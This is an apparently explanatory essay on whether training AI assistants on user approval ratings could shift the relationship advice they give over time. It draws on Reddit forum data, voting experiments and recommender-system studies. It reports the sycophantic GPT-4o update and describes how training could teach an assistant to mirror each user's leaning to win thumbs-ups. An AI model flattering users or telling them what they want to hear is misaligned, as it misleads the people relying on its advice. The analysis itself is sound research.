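# Can training on user approval ratings gradually shift the advice AI models give?

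## How approval ratings enter training, and what would count as drift

Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI can react to an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or sometimes a heart. Developers collect these approval ratings and can train later versions of the model to earn more positive ones. People also ask assistants about personal problems, so the kind of advice they rate highly could affect the advice that others get later.

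On Reddit's r/relationship_advice, where readers vote on responses, advice to end the relationship appears to have become more common over the years. An assistant trained on thumbs-ups might slowly shift in the same way without anyone intending it. Whether it would depends on how the ratings enter training and what else influences the model alongside them.

One example recurs throughout. A user tells an assistant that her boyfriend forgot her birthday, goes quiet when she complains and spends most weekends with his friends, and she asks whether she should leave him. The assistant has only her account to go on. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI discusses nearly the same question and writes that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" and should help the user think it through.

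### From a click to a changed model

Suppose the assistant tells her to leave and she presses thumbs-up. The developer first stores the exchange. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps the entire conversation around a rating for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users can still send ratings after opting out of having their conversations used for training.

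The most detailed account here of the later steps comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's assistant on heart reactions. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart. The hearts cluster in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to say goodbye.

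There are too few clicks to score all the answers that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer and a label: 1 if the answer got a heart, 0 if it did not. They raised the share of hearted answers to 10% so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from. Most of the zeros come from people who did not react at all. If the user in the example finds the advice useful but closes the app without reacting, the answer she received goes into the data as a 0.

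The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In Meta's version, the assistant wrote four answers each time and training favoured the highest-scoring one, over about 10,000 steps. If the four answers for our user were "leave him", "talk to him first", "try counselling" and a set of questions, and "leave him" scored highest, the assistant would become slightly more likely to give that advice to the next person with a similar story. One such run took a day or two on 256 specialised chips, which a large company can easily afford to repeat.

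Developers usually combine the approval score with other signals. Meta's team combined three reward models, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture, which covers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written principles, and whether users like them. These weights and the number of training steps set the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers. This balance is hard to get right. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra signal in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, then withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users beyond what the facts or good judgment support.

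Developers usually add a brake as well. They keep a frozen copy of the earlier version, called the reference model, and subtract points from the new model's score as its answers move away from what the reference model would have written. The common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part. Training then tries to maximise

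average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which is simple to state for two competing answers:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap ÷ β)

If the reference model recommends "leave" and "talk first" equally often, and the score gap divided by β is 0.2 in favour of leaving, one round of training moves "leave" from 50% to about 55%. The penalty keeps the change small, but any steady gap in the scores still shifts the odds a little. If the developers make each new version the reference for the next round, and the gap stays the same, five rounds take "leave" to about 73%, whereas if they keep the original model as the reference, it is still at about 55% after five rounds. Real training only approximates this arithmetic, but a penalty that works well within one round can fail to stop gradual drift across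 many.

Ratings can also influence which model users get without being used in training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Han and colleagues propose using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to block a release that users would like less. A company that repeatedly releases the better-liked of two candidates is selecting for approval, even if it doesn't train on the ratings.

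### Whose judgment the training uses

Preference training is the general name for adjusting a model to produce more of the answers people rate highly or choose over others. For much of its history, these people were paid annotators. They follow written guidelines and typically compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, uses only the difference between the two scores. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator would choose it. Meta's helpfulness model worked this way.

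Han and colleagues object that annotators' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. That is fair, but it can also be useful that an annotator reading the birthday story has no stake in it. The annotator may also have guidelines against judging people who aren't in the conversation. The user, by contrast, told the story herself and may well be hoping for a particular reply. She also rates a single answer without seeing an alternative, minutes after asking and perhaps months before she can know how the decision turned out.

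A third source of judgment is another AI model, which grades answers against written principles. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec, as *SpecEval* (2025) describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target for both training and evaluation, and concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it. The revision announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, in October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. A grader using such principles could mark down the advice "leave him" for relying on only one side of the story, even if users would have given it many hearts.

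*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, reports that developers now often add training data generated from written principles, while human feedback still plays a central role. So if an assistant's advice changes, the fact that the company collects thumbs-ups does not show that they caused the change.

### What drift would look like

Drift here means a cumulative change, across rounds of training or model versions, in the advice given to the same kind of question. An assistant that flatters people as much today as it did in its first version is sycophantic but has not drifted. A rise in breakup advice does not prove drift if more people in violent relationships have started writing in. The clean test is to ask successive versions identical questions.

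Drift can take three forms. The invented numbers below show how each form would change the answers given to 200 users who all tell the birthday story. Half of them hint that they want to leave, and half that they want to stay.

| Version of the assistant | Told to leave, of 100 who lean toward leaving | Told to leave, of 100 who lean toward staying | Different suggestions across all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
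| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| After directional drift | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| After mirroring | 58 | 2 | 30 |
| After convergence | 40 | 20 | 5 |

Directional drift shifts the advice to all users toward one recommendation. Here that is "leave", but it could also be "stay" or "see a counsellor". Mirroring shifts the advice to each user toward what that user already favours. In the table, the total number of people told to leave is 60 both before and after mirroring, so a researcher who counted only breakup advice would find no change. Convergence is a fall in the variety of advice, whatever its direction. The assistant recommends leaving as often as before, but it no longer suggests a trial separation or a talk with a friend, or asks about money, and everyone gets some selection from the same five suggestions.

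The forms can occur together. Directional drift that goes far enough also produces convergence, since everyone ends up with the same answer. Mirroring can also be hard to tell apart from directional drift. If most people who ask whether to leave are already inclined to go, mirroring will appear in the totals as a general move toward "leave". Only a test that varies the user's leaning while holding the facts fixed will distinguish them.

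The comparison with forums is weakest here, because most voters on a forum are onlookers, who may prefer the same kind of verdict, while an assistant's answer is usually rated only by the person who asked for it. We should therefore expect mirroring, where the answer agrees with the asker's own view, more from assistants than from forums. A reward model that takes the whole conversation as input can pick up hints of that view.

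### Where the claim could break

The claim that approval ratings gradually shift advice rests on three assumptions: people rate certain advice higher, training on those ratings produces more of it, and the effect accumulates over repeated rounds. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

To test whether ratings reward particular advice, researchers would show people randomly assigned answers to their own questions that differ in the recommendation but match in length and warmth. If users rate "leave him" above "talk to him first" whatever they were leaning toward, the ratings reward directional drift. If the higher-rated answer depends on the user's leaning, the ratings reward mirroring. Equal ratings, or a preference for balanced answers, would mean that the ratings reward neither. Ratings from live products are weaker evidence because users choose what to ask and whether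 to rate. Sharma and colleagues, who analysed such ratings, note that they could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Testing whether training on ratings changes a model's recommendations requires models that differ only in how much the ratings count. Meta's three versions, identical apart from the weight on hearts, are a good template. The test would put the same relationship questions to each version. If the recommendations don't change as the weight rises, the ratings aren't having the proposed effect. The reward model might have learned to favor a cheerful tone regardless of what is recommended. The helpfulness and safety scores might also outweigh the reward model's score, or the penalty for diverging from the reference model might be strong enough to prevent a change.

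One study suggests that users can rate risky answers highly without training making those answers more common. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers then wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, had Claude write 32 responses to each, and selected the ones that a standard preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. Stronger selection did not change the share of risky answers much. That preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result doesn't show what one trained on raw thumbs-ups would do.

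The claim that shifts accumulate over successive updates is the hardest link to test, and comparing a model before and after one update cannot establish it. A proper experiment would run several rounds, with people rating the newest model's answers each time, and include a control model trained for the same number of rounds without the ratings. A shift that kept growing would support the claim. The claim would fail if the shift levelled off after the first round, or if users began to give lower ratings to advice that had become too blunt.

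By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, the stage that turns a general text-predicting model into an assistant. But OpenAI says this stage starts from a pre-trained base model, which it first tunes on good answers written by people or existing models. If every update starts from the same base, drift cannot accumulate in the model itself. It would have to pass through the training data, in old models' answers reused as examples and in users' ratings of those answers. This feedback loop, in which a model's output shapes the data used to train the next version, may be a good deal weaker than the five-round arithmetic above suggests.

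A trend in real conversations would not prove that training on approval ratings had shifted the advice either. Users change over time, as do their questions and what they are willing to confide. Companies also change their models' advice on purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI announced new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions, so if ChatGPT's answers to breakup questions grew more alike after that date, the cause could be that policy rather than approval ratings.

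### Why a change is not automatically a worsening

All these tests measure change from the first version's advice, which may itself have been wrong. An early model might have told everyone to communicate better, including a user whose partner hits her. It would be an improvement if later versions more often told her to leave. Less variety would also be an improvement if every user who described violence now got sound safety advice. Answers that follow the user's leaning can be reasonable too, because someone who wants to leave may know things about the relationship that they didn't mention.

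Ratings carry information about such failures. A thumbs-down, as OpenAI puts it, "usually means something went wrong", and a developer who ignored ratings would lose some of those warnings. But a user can like an answer and still be worse off for it. In the October 2026 Model Spec, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It equally criticises a model that privately decides what a person really wants, which it calls a risk of paternalism. OpenAI suggests that the model instead raise overlooked consequences, such as the regret that may follow an angry email, and leave the decision to the user.

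Sharma and colleagues offer a more exact standard. They ask whether the person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their values. They do not count changing one's behaviour or deferring to advice as harm in itself. For the woman with the forgotten birthday, the test is whether the assistant's answer gave her a more accurate view of her relationship and led to a decision she would still stand by later. Her thumbs-up, given a minute after reading the answer, is weak evidence of either.

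## Records and experiments from forums that vote on advice

Reddit users had been voting on one another's relationship advice for more than a decade when ChatGPT was released. Their comments and scores are public, so outsiders can study years of advice, which few people outside the AI companies can do with assistants' chats.

### Fifteen years of advice on r/relationship_advice

According to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025), a high-school student named Ryan Lester opened r/relationship_advice in June 2009 to take relationship questions from a general question forum, whose users had grown annoyed by them. Reagle puts its membership at 11.9 million. Anyone can reply to a post, and Reddit normally shows high-scoring replies near the top, where more people will read them.

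George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, wanted to know whether the forum deserved its reputation for telling every couple to break up. In an interview with the online magazine Pirate Wires, he described using AI to pick out the most upvoted comments on every post since 2010 and sort them by the kind of advice they gave. The relationship columnist Logan Levkoff writes in *Love, Unpacked with Logan* that this came to 1.1 million comments. Advice to end the relationship or cut contact rose steeply, as did advice to set boundaries or go to therapy. Nearly every other kind declined, including advice to communicate, compromise and give each other space. By 2025, roughly half of these popular comments recommended leaving.

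Leaving was already the most common advice in 2010. Samuel James, who discussed Shao's chart in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, writes that commenters that year suggested leaving about four times as often as compromise and were "10% more likely" to suggest leaving than communicating. He doesn't say whether that means 10% more comments or a gap of ten percentage points. By 2025, commenters were recommending leaving about three times as often as communicating.

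If James meant that "leave" started with a tenth more comments than "communicate", the ratio between them rose from 1.1 to 3. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the increase is about 7% a year, which a regular reader might never notice, though James describes the rise as steepest since 2020. The forum was only about a year old in 2010, so a long history of voting can't explain why "leave" started out ahead, but voting might explain the later growth. That growth resembles directional drift. It is less clear that the variety of advice fell, since advice about therapy and boundaries also became more common.

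### What else could explain the trend

The problems described in the posts may have become worse. Pirate Wires describes a woman whose boyfriend stole the money she was saving for vet bills, and the top comment told her to dump him and call the police. If stories like hers became more common, sensible commenters would recommend leaving more often. But Pirate Wires also describes a 23-year-old who was worn down by his girlfriend's anxiety and depression, and every commenter told him to break up too, though that is only one thread, picked for an article about the trend. A better check would sort posts by problem and compare the advice for each problem from year to year. The published accounts of Shao's chart give only totals for all posts. Sorting them is feasible, since PsyPost (2022) reports that Entwistle and colleagues used language analysis to find the 25 most common problems in 184,631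 posts on the sister forum r/relationships. Two of those problems concerned communication. If people who complained of poor communication were told to leave much more often in 2025 than in 2010, worse posts would be a weak explanation.

Some of the stories are invented. Reagle (2025), in *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, traces hoaxes in advice columns back to 1693 and cites a troll's handbook recounting 77 hoaxes across 16 Reddit forums. A hoaxer who wants attention has good reason to invent a partner nobody would stay with. To produce the trend, though, hoaxes would have to make up a growing share of posts. AI has made hoaxes easier to write, but the rise was well under way when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of the forum advice from the last few years may also have come from AI assistants. Pirate Wires judges that a chatbot almost certainly wrote one top comment with 14,000 upvotes.

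The membership also changed. The forum had 2.6 million subscribers and about 1,500 new posts a day when MEL Magazine profiled it, and more than five million subscribers by June 2021, according to Refinery29 (2021). Podcasts, YouTubers and TikTok channels retell Reddit posts to large audiences, and newcomers who arrive that way may be looking for a good story with a clear villain. Some people who disliked the harshness went elsewhere. Reagle describes how dissatisfied moderators took over r/relationships to run what one of them called "a kinder, gentler version". The advice could therefore have become harsher even if no commenter changed their mind. Following the same commenters over several years would show whether their own advice changed.

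As a forum grows and posts get more replies, the top comments can change even if the writers and voters don't. Suppose 30% of all replies recommend leaving, and voters always push one of these to the top if there is one. A post with one reply then has a 30% chance of having "leave" at the top. With three replies the chance is 66%, and with ten it is 97%. Real voters are less consistent, but even a mild preference has more effect when they have more replies to choose from.

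Shao selected popular comments, so his chart reflects both what people wrote and what voters liked. If 30% of replies say "leave" and each of those is twice as likely as any other reply to reach the top, 46% of top comments will say "leave". A chart of top comments would look the same whether voters had started to favor that advice or writers had started giving it more often. Comparing top comments with all comments, year by year, would separate the two effects. Shao had to filter out the less popular comments, so someone could probably make this comparison with the same data.

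A wider cultural change could have influenced both writers and voters. In *The Relationship Advice Making us Lonelier*, the psychiatrist Samantha Boardman describes patients who have cut off relatives over disagreements that she thinks an earlier generation might have worked through. Levkoff considers the more hopeful explanation that people have become better at recognising unhealthy relationships, but doubts it. Neither offers data to settle the matter. Newspaper advice columns would make a useful comparison because readers don't vote on the answers. If columnists had moved toward "leave" at the same pace, voting would seem much less important.

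Finally, the AI that sorted the comments will have made mistakes. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2025) explains that when Pew researchers sorted Reddit posts and comments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, they based its instructions on the codebooks their staff had used to label a validation set. That lets researchers measure how often the model and the human coders disagree. The published accounts of Shao's work report no comparable check. Mistakes at a constant rate would tend to flatten a trend, but mistakes that changed over the years could create one, for instance if the model recognised "go no contact" more reliably than the phrases people used in 2010. Mixed advice, such as "tell him how you feel, and leave if he shrugs", could also go in either category. Still, it would take a lot of such errors to turn a near-even split into three to one.

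Popular advice on the forum very probably moved toward leaving, but the chart can't show how much of that shift the votes caused. We need experiments to measure that.

### How votes affect later votes and later writing

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether a vote attracts more votes. To separate this effect from the quality of the comments, they gave randomly chosen comments an artificial upvote or downvote and left others alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average.

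Downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other readers to upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out. MIT News reports that upvotes led to more upvotes for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that this happened merely because an early upvote attracted more cheerful voters. Within the groups the team examined, people gave a larger share of upvotes after seeing one, which suggests that some of them changed their opinion of the comment.

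*Rating Effects* describes a similar experiment on Reddit, in which 30,998 new posts received one random upvote, 30,796 received one random downvote, and 31,225 received neither.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains that the researchers recorded each post's score four days later. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports that upvoted posts finished significantly higher than untouched ones and downvoted posts significantly lower, once the analysis limited the influence of a few posts with enormous scores. So other readers on Reddit did not fully correct an unfair downvote.

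On an advice thread, this herding would make the winning comment partly a matter of luck. If "leave him" and "talk to him first" are equally good replies, whichever gets an early upvote has an advantage. Luck alone wouldn't favour leaving over talking, but if voters already lean slightly toward "leave", herding would widen its lead. These experiments measured votes and scores, but not what people wrote afterwards.

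Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied what people post after others reward them. They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish. They compared the likes and shares a user's outrage received on one day with how much outrage that user expressed the next day. Their model adjusted for factors including the user's followers, how often the user tweeted and how much outrage the user had expressed in the past week.

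When a user's outrage received twice the usual feedback, they expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. This small effect was even smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, which is evidence against the idea that every new round of likes influences people as much as the last. The finding is only a correlation, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 participants each.

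Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from a made-up network. Half saw a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets were outraged, and the other half saw only neutral tweets. Everyone then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In one experiment, outrage earned more likes on average whichever feed people had seen. On the first choice, before any likes arrived, the outraged-feed group favored outrage by odds of almost five to one, while the neutral-feed group favored neutral tweets by 1.7 to one. The likes then raised the odds of choosing outrage by about 10% per choice in the neutral-feed group and 4% in the outraged-feed group, who had less left to learn.

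The other experiment rewarded participants for tweeting in whichever style their feed had shown. This time, people with a neutral feed learned to post more neutral tweets. So likes push people toward whatever the audience rewards, which need not be outrage. A forum whose voters preferred advice like "talk to him first" could in principle teach its commenters to give more patient advice.

Participants in these experiments picked from ready-made political tweets and had a reason to seek likes, so they imperfectly represent people writing advice to strangers. But some forums give commenters a similar reason to seek votes. On r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, whoever writes the most upvoted comment earns a point toward a title. Reagle reports that 86 commenters have reached "Craptain", which takes 150 points. The forum also turns votes into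 an official verdict. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) explains that the site's software waits 18 hours, adds up the upvotes for comments supporting each judgment and labels the post with the winner. Three "not the asshole" comments with 50, 40 and 30 upvotes would beat one opposing comment with 100, and the label wouldn't show how close the vote was.

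There is good evidence that votes attract more votes on some topics, and that people post more of what earns them likes. But none of these experiments randomly assigned votes to relationship advice and then tracked what the commenters wrote next, so the link between the experiments and Shao's chart is untested.

### Onlookers' votes and askers' ratings

The people who vote on r/relationship_advice mostly don't have to live with the result. Levkoff points out that strangers "lose nothing if they get it wrong", and Pirate Wires compares the forum to reality television. Voters also see one another's reactions. In a Twitter survey, Brady, Luo and colleagues found that observers inferred more outrage from messages than the people who wrote them reported feeling. A thread full of "dump him" may look angrier than its commenters are, and set a harsher example for whoever comments next. *Perceived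 Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a small group of condemners might grow as others see the condemnation and join in. Someone rating an assistant's answer in a private chat doesn't see other people's reactions.

Suppose the woman with the forgotten birthday posts her story on the forum, and 60% of its readers prefer "leave him" to "talk to him first". If 101 of them each vote independently for one of the two, "leave him" wins about 98% of the time. Majority voting turns a moderate preference into a near-certain verdict. The next person with a similar story faces the same voters and gets the same verdict, whatever she was hoping to hear. This favours directional drift and convergence among the top comments, though people who disagree can keep writing, and readers can find their comments by scrolling down.

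Suppose 100 people take the birthday story to an assistant. Sixty lean toward leaving, 40 lean toward staying, and each gives a thumbs-up only to advice that matches their leaning. If the assistant's training gives it no way to distinguish the two groups, telling everyone to leave gets 60 thumbs-ups and telling everyone to stay gets 40. Training on those ratings would favour telling everyone to leave, just as the forum's voting does. But if the assistant can detect each person's leaning, it can get all 100 by telling each of them what they want to hear. At 80% accuracy, this approach still gets 80 thumbs-ups, and it beats telling everyone to leave whenever accuracy is above 60%.

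The form of drift therefore depends on how much users reveal about their leaning. A long, angry account of a boyfriend's failings reveals a lot, so the model is more likely to mirror the user. A bare question such as "should I leave someone who forgot my birthday?" reveals less, so training would push the answer toward whatever most askers prefer. This assumes that people give higher ratings to advice that matches their leaning, which experiments on ratings would need to test.

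The forum evidence on herding shouldn't carry over to ratings of AI advice. Users don't see one another's thumbs-ups, so a lucky early rating can't attract others the way it did in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. Users also lack the correction that a forum provides, because nobody else is there to object when they approve of bad advice. The developer pools their ratings with other people's only later, to train a reward model.

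Replies can also compete during training, as they did when Meta's assistant wrote four drafts for each prompt. If the assistant recommended "leave" in 30% of its drafts and the reward model always scored those highest, the winning draft would recommend "leave" 76% of the time. An updated assistant can give its new advice to everyone at once, while a new habit spreads through a forum one commenter at a time. A developer can also withdraw a bad update within days, but no moderator can reverse the habits of millions of members that quickly.

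Forum advice could also reach assistants without any approval ratings. In Mere Orthodoxy, James argues that assistants will repeat Reddit's enthusiasm for breakups because AI companies train on Reddit and their assistants draw on it for answers. However, an assistant's advice can differ from the forum's. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares human and AI answers to the same posts. In one post, the poster's friends had gone on holiday without them, calling them a bad influence, even though the poster had been covering for those friends. The human reply said that one friend, Luke, "did you dirt", while an AI model expressed sympathy and suggested an open conversation with Luke. This single pair of answers proves little about assistants in general.

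Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube, can learn from each person's reaction to what that person was shown. An assistant trained on thumbs-ups can learn the same way, so in this respect it is more like a recommender system than a forum, where onlookers vote on the advice.

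## Simulations and field studies of recommender systems

A recommender system can learn whether people like a video only after they come across it, often because the system recommended it. The data used to retrain the system therefore reflect both viewers' tastes and the system's earlier recommendations. In simulations, this feedback loop usually narrows what people see. Experiments with real users have mostly tested instead whether a feed changes people's opinions, and the effects have generally been small or too weak to detect.

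### How a recommender learns from clicks it caused

Suppose a website offers two videos about relationship trouble, one on leaving and one on talking things through. Its 1,000 daily visitors like them equally. Each visitor watches one, and 60% pick whichever is at the top of the page. On the first day the site shuffles the order for each visitor, and by luck "leaving" gets 510 clicks and "talking" gets 490. After training on these clicks, the site's recommender puts "leaving" on top for everyone. The next day "leaving" gets 600 clicks and "talking" gets 400. After ten days the totals are 5,910 and 4,090. That looks like good evidence that people prefer the video about leaving, though visitors still like both equally. If the site then drops its less popular videos, "talking" can no longer get clicks.

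The site's mistake was to count clicks without allowing for the order of items on the page. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this problem with 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and every user picked one item, favouring those they expected to enjoy and those near the top of their list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the one in first place for a user to choose it. The simulation covered four common kinds of recommender, including one that promoted whatever was popular. For comparison, it included one that ranked items at random and an ideal one with access to each user's true tastes.

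People with similar tastes should pick some of the same items, so Chaney and colleagues measured how much more alike users' choices became than they would have been under the ideal recommender. They paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had picked by the number at least one of them had picked. Two users who had each picked ten items, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or one third.

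When the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran unchanged for another 50, users' choices became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders instead retrained in every round for 90 rounds, all but the random one made choices more alike than the ideal. This excess similarity kept growing and didn't make users enjoy their choices more. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of their nearest match. But in a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to correct for the recommender's influence, and this made choices less alike and more enjoyable.

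*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from a simulation that started with real film ratings from the site MovieLens. In each round, the system recommended films to simulated users, added their ratings to its data and retrained. The average distance between films, calculated from tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous", fell by about 7%, from 6.75 at the start to 6.30 by the tenth round. By the fortieth round, one user who had begun with a wide mix was getting mostly science fiction and war films. However, the simulated users watched everything the system recommended and gave exactly the ratings it had predicted. Real users sometimes hate a film the system predicted they would love, and those ratings would correct some of its mistakes.

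### When a loop runs away

Being shown something repeatedly might also change how much a person likes it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this possibility by following one user's interest in an item, which could rise or fall each time the system showed it. In the simplest version,

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

where k is the effect of the user's existing interest and b is a constant push. Take b as zero and a starting interest of 1. If k is 0.1, interest reaches about 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, it falls to about 0.35 after ten and almost nothing after fifty. A positive k means that each showing strengthens whatever the user already feels, including dislike. A mildly negative k means that the reaction wears off and interest settles at a stable level. Someone who keeps reading "leave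 him" might come to think it obvious, or might get tired of hearing it, and the mathematics can't tell us which.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it eventually moves further from its starting point than any given limit. They then add chance to the model and prove two results for an item that the system keeps showing forever. The first is that interest is sure to reach such extremes if there is some level above which it always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. This condition is very easy to meet. Even a user whose interest fluctuates around a stable level could meet it if very large fluctuations are possible, and would then reach extremes given enough time. The second result is that interest goes to an extreme and never returns. This also requires that each step have a maximum size and that, once interest is far from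 the middle, the average step push it further out by at least some fixed amount. A user who gets bored as interest grows would break this last condition. The second result is closer to what people usually mean by a runaway loop, but it needs a much stronger assumption about users.

The team also ran simulations in which interests did reinforce themselves. The recommender showed five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Unless the recommender chose at random, its recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Recommenders with direct access to the user's interests narrowed them faster than those that had to learn them by trial and error.

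Exploration, which means showing items other than the current favourites, usually slowed the process. But when the recommender already had perfect information about the user's interests, a little randomness sped it up, because it led to items that would capture the user's interest faster than the original favourites. Larger amounts of randomness slowed it down again.

A growing pool of items can also help, but only if the recommender tries the new ones. With a fixed pool, a recommender that runs forever must show some items repeatedly. If new items keep arriving at a steady rate, it can limit how often it shows each one. In the simulations, a recommender that always tried unseen items first stopped the runaway growth even when new items arrived at a slowing rate. Another, which explored less, needed a steady supply. The recommenders with perfect knowledge never stopped it, because they kept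 choosing the items with the highest expected performance.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, add confirmation bias, the tendency to favour things that fit what one already likes or believes. Leaving aside any general tendency to be generous or harsh, their model gives

chance of a positive reaction = (1 + s)^β ÷ [(1 + s)^β + (1 − s)^β]

where s is the match between user and item, from −1 to 1, and β is the strength of the bias. For a fairly good match of 0.5, the chance of a positive reaction is 75% when β is 1 and more than 99% when β is 5. Positive reactions move the user's interests toward the item, and negative ones move them away.

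In simulations that started with data from the review sites Ciao and Epinions, recommendations covered a narrower range of categories over time, and stronger confirmation bias narrowed the range further. Users formed clusters, with similar interests within each cluster and large differences between clusters. This looks more like mirroring than drift in one direction.

Tang and colleagues describe the narrowing as inevitable, but their proofs cover only the special case where users have no general tendency to be generous or harsh and the recommender ignores their friends' tastes. The proof that two users grow more alike also applies only if they already share a strong enough leaning. The model uses the same numbers for a user's real interests and for the system's estimate of them, so it can't represent a system that narrows its recommendations while tastes stay the same, as Chaney's simulation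 could. The narrowing could also be reduced with fairly little loss of accuracy. On the Ciao data, reordering each list for variety raised the measure of category variety by 15% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Giving negative reactions slightly more weight than positive ones raised variety by 6% and lowered accuracy by 2%.

### What real feeds show people

In early 2023, Twitter's feed favoured tweets that its algorithm predicted a user would engage with, for example by replying or by lingering on the tweet for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), 806 users rated the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown them, mixed with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations,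 and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Although the algorithm chose political tweets that users were likely to engage with, users wanted them less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues also built each user a timeline of the ten tweets they most wanted to see. A thumbs-up is closer to this deliberate judgment than to lingering on a tweet. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Each user chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the original algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about approval ratings, because asking people what they want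 can remove some of the hostility that engagement ranking promotes and still give them more of what they already agree with.

The Twitter study took a single snapshot, so it can't show whether the feed was getting worse. Evidence from YouTube suggests that recommendations on a live product don't necessarily become steadily more extreme. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own preferences. When a partisan viewer switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the earlier preference within about 30 videos, although the home page took longer. They conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, its recommendations have, if anything, had a moderating influence. This is somewhat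 reassuring, but it describes a system the company had already changed after years of criticism that it radicalised viewers.

### Opinions change less than feeds do

Large changes to a feed can leave opinions almost unchanged. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Over periods of up to three months, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, which is hostility toward supporters of the other party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, another experiment from the same election, reduced the content that 23,377 users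 saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs.

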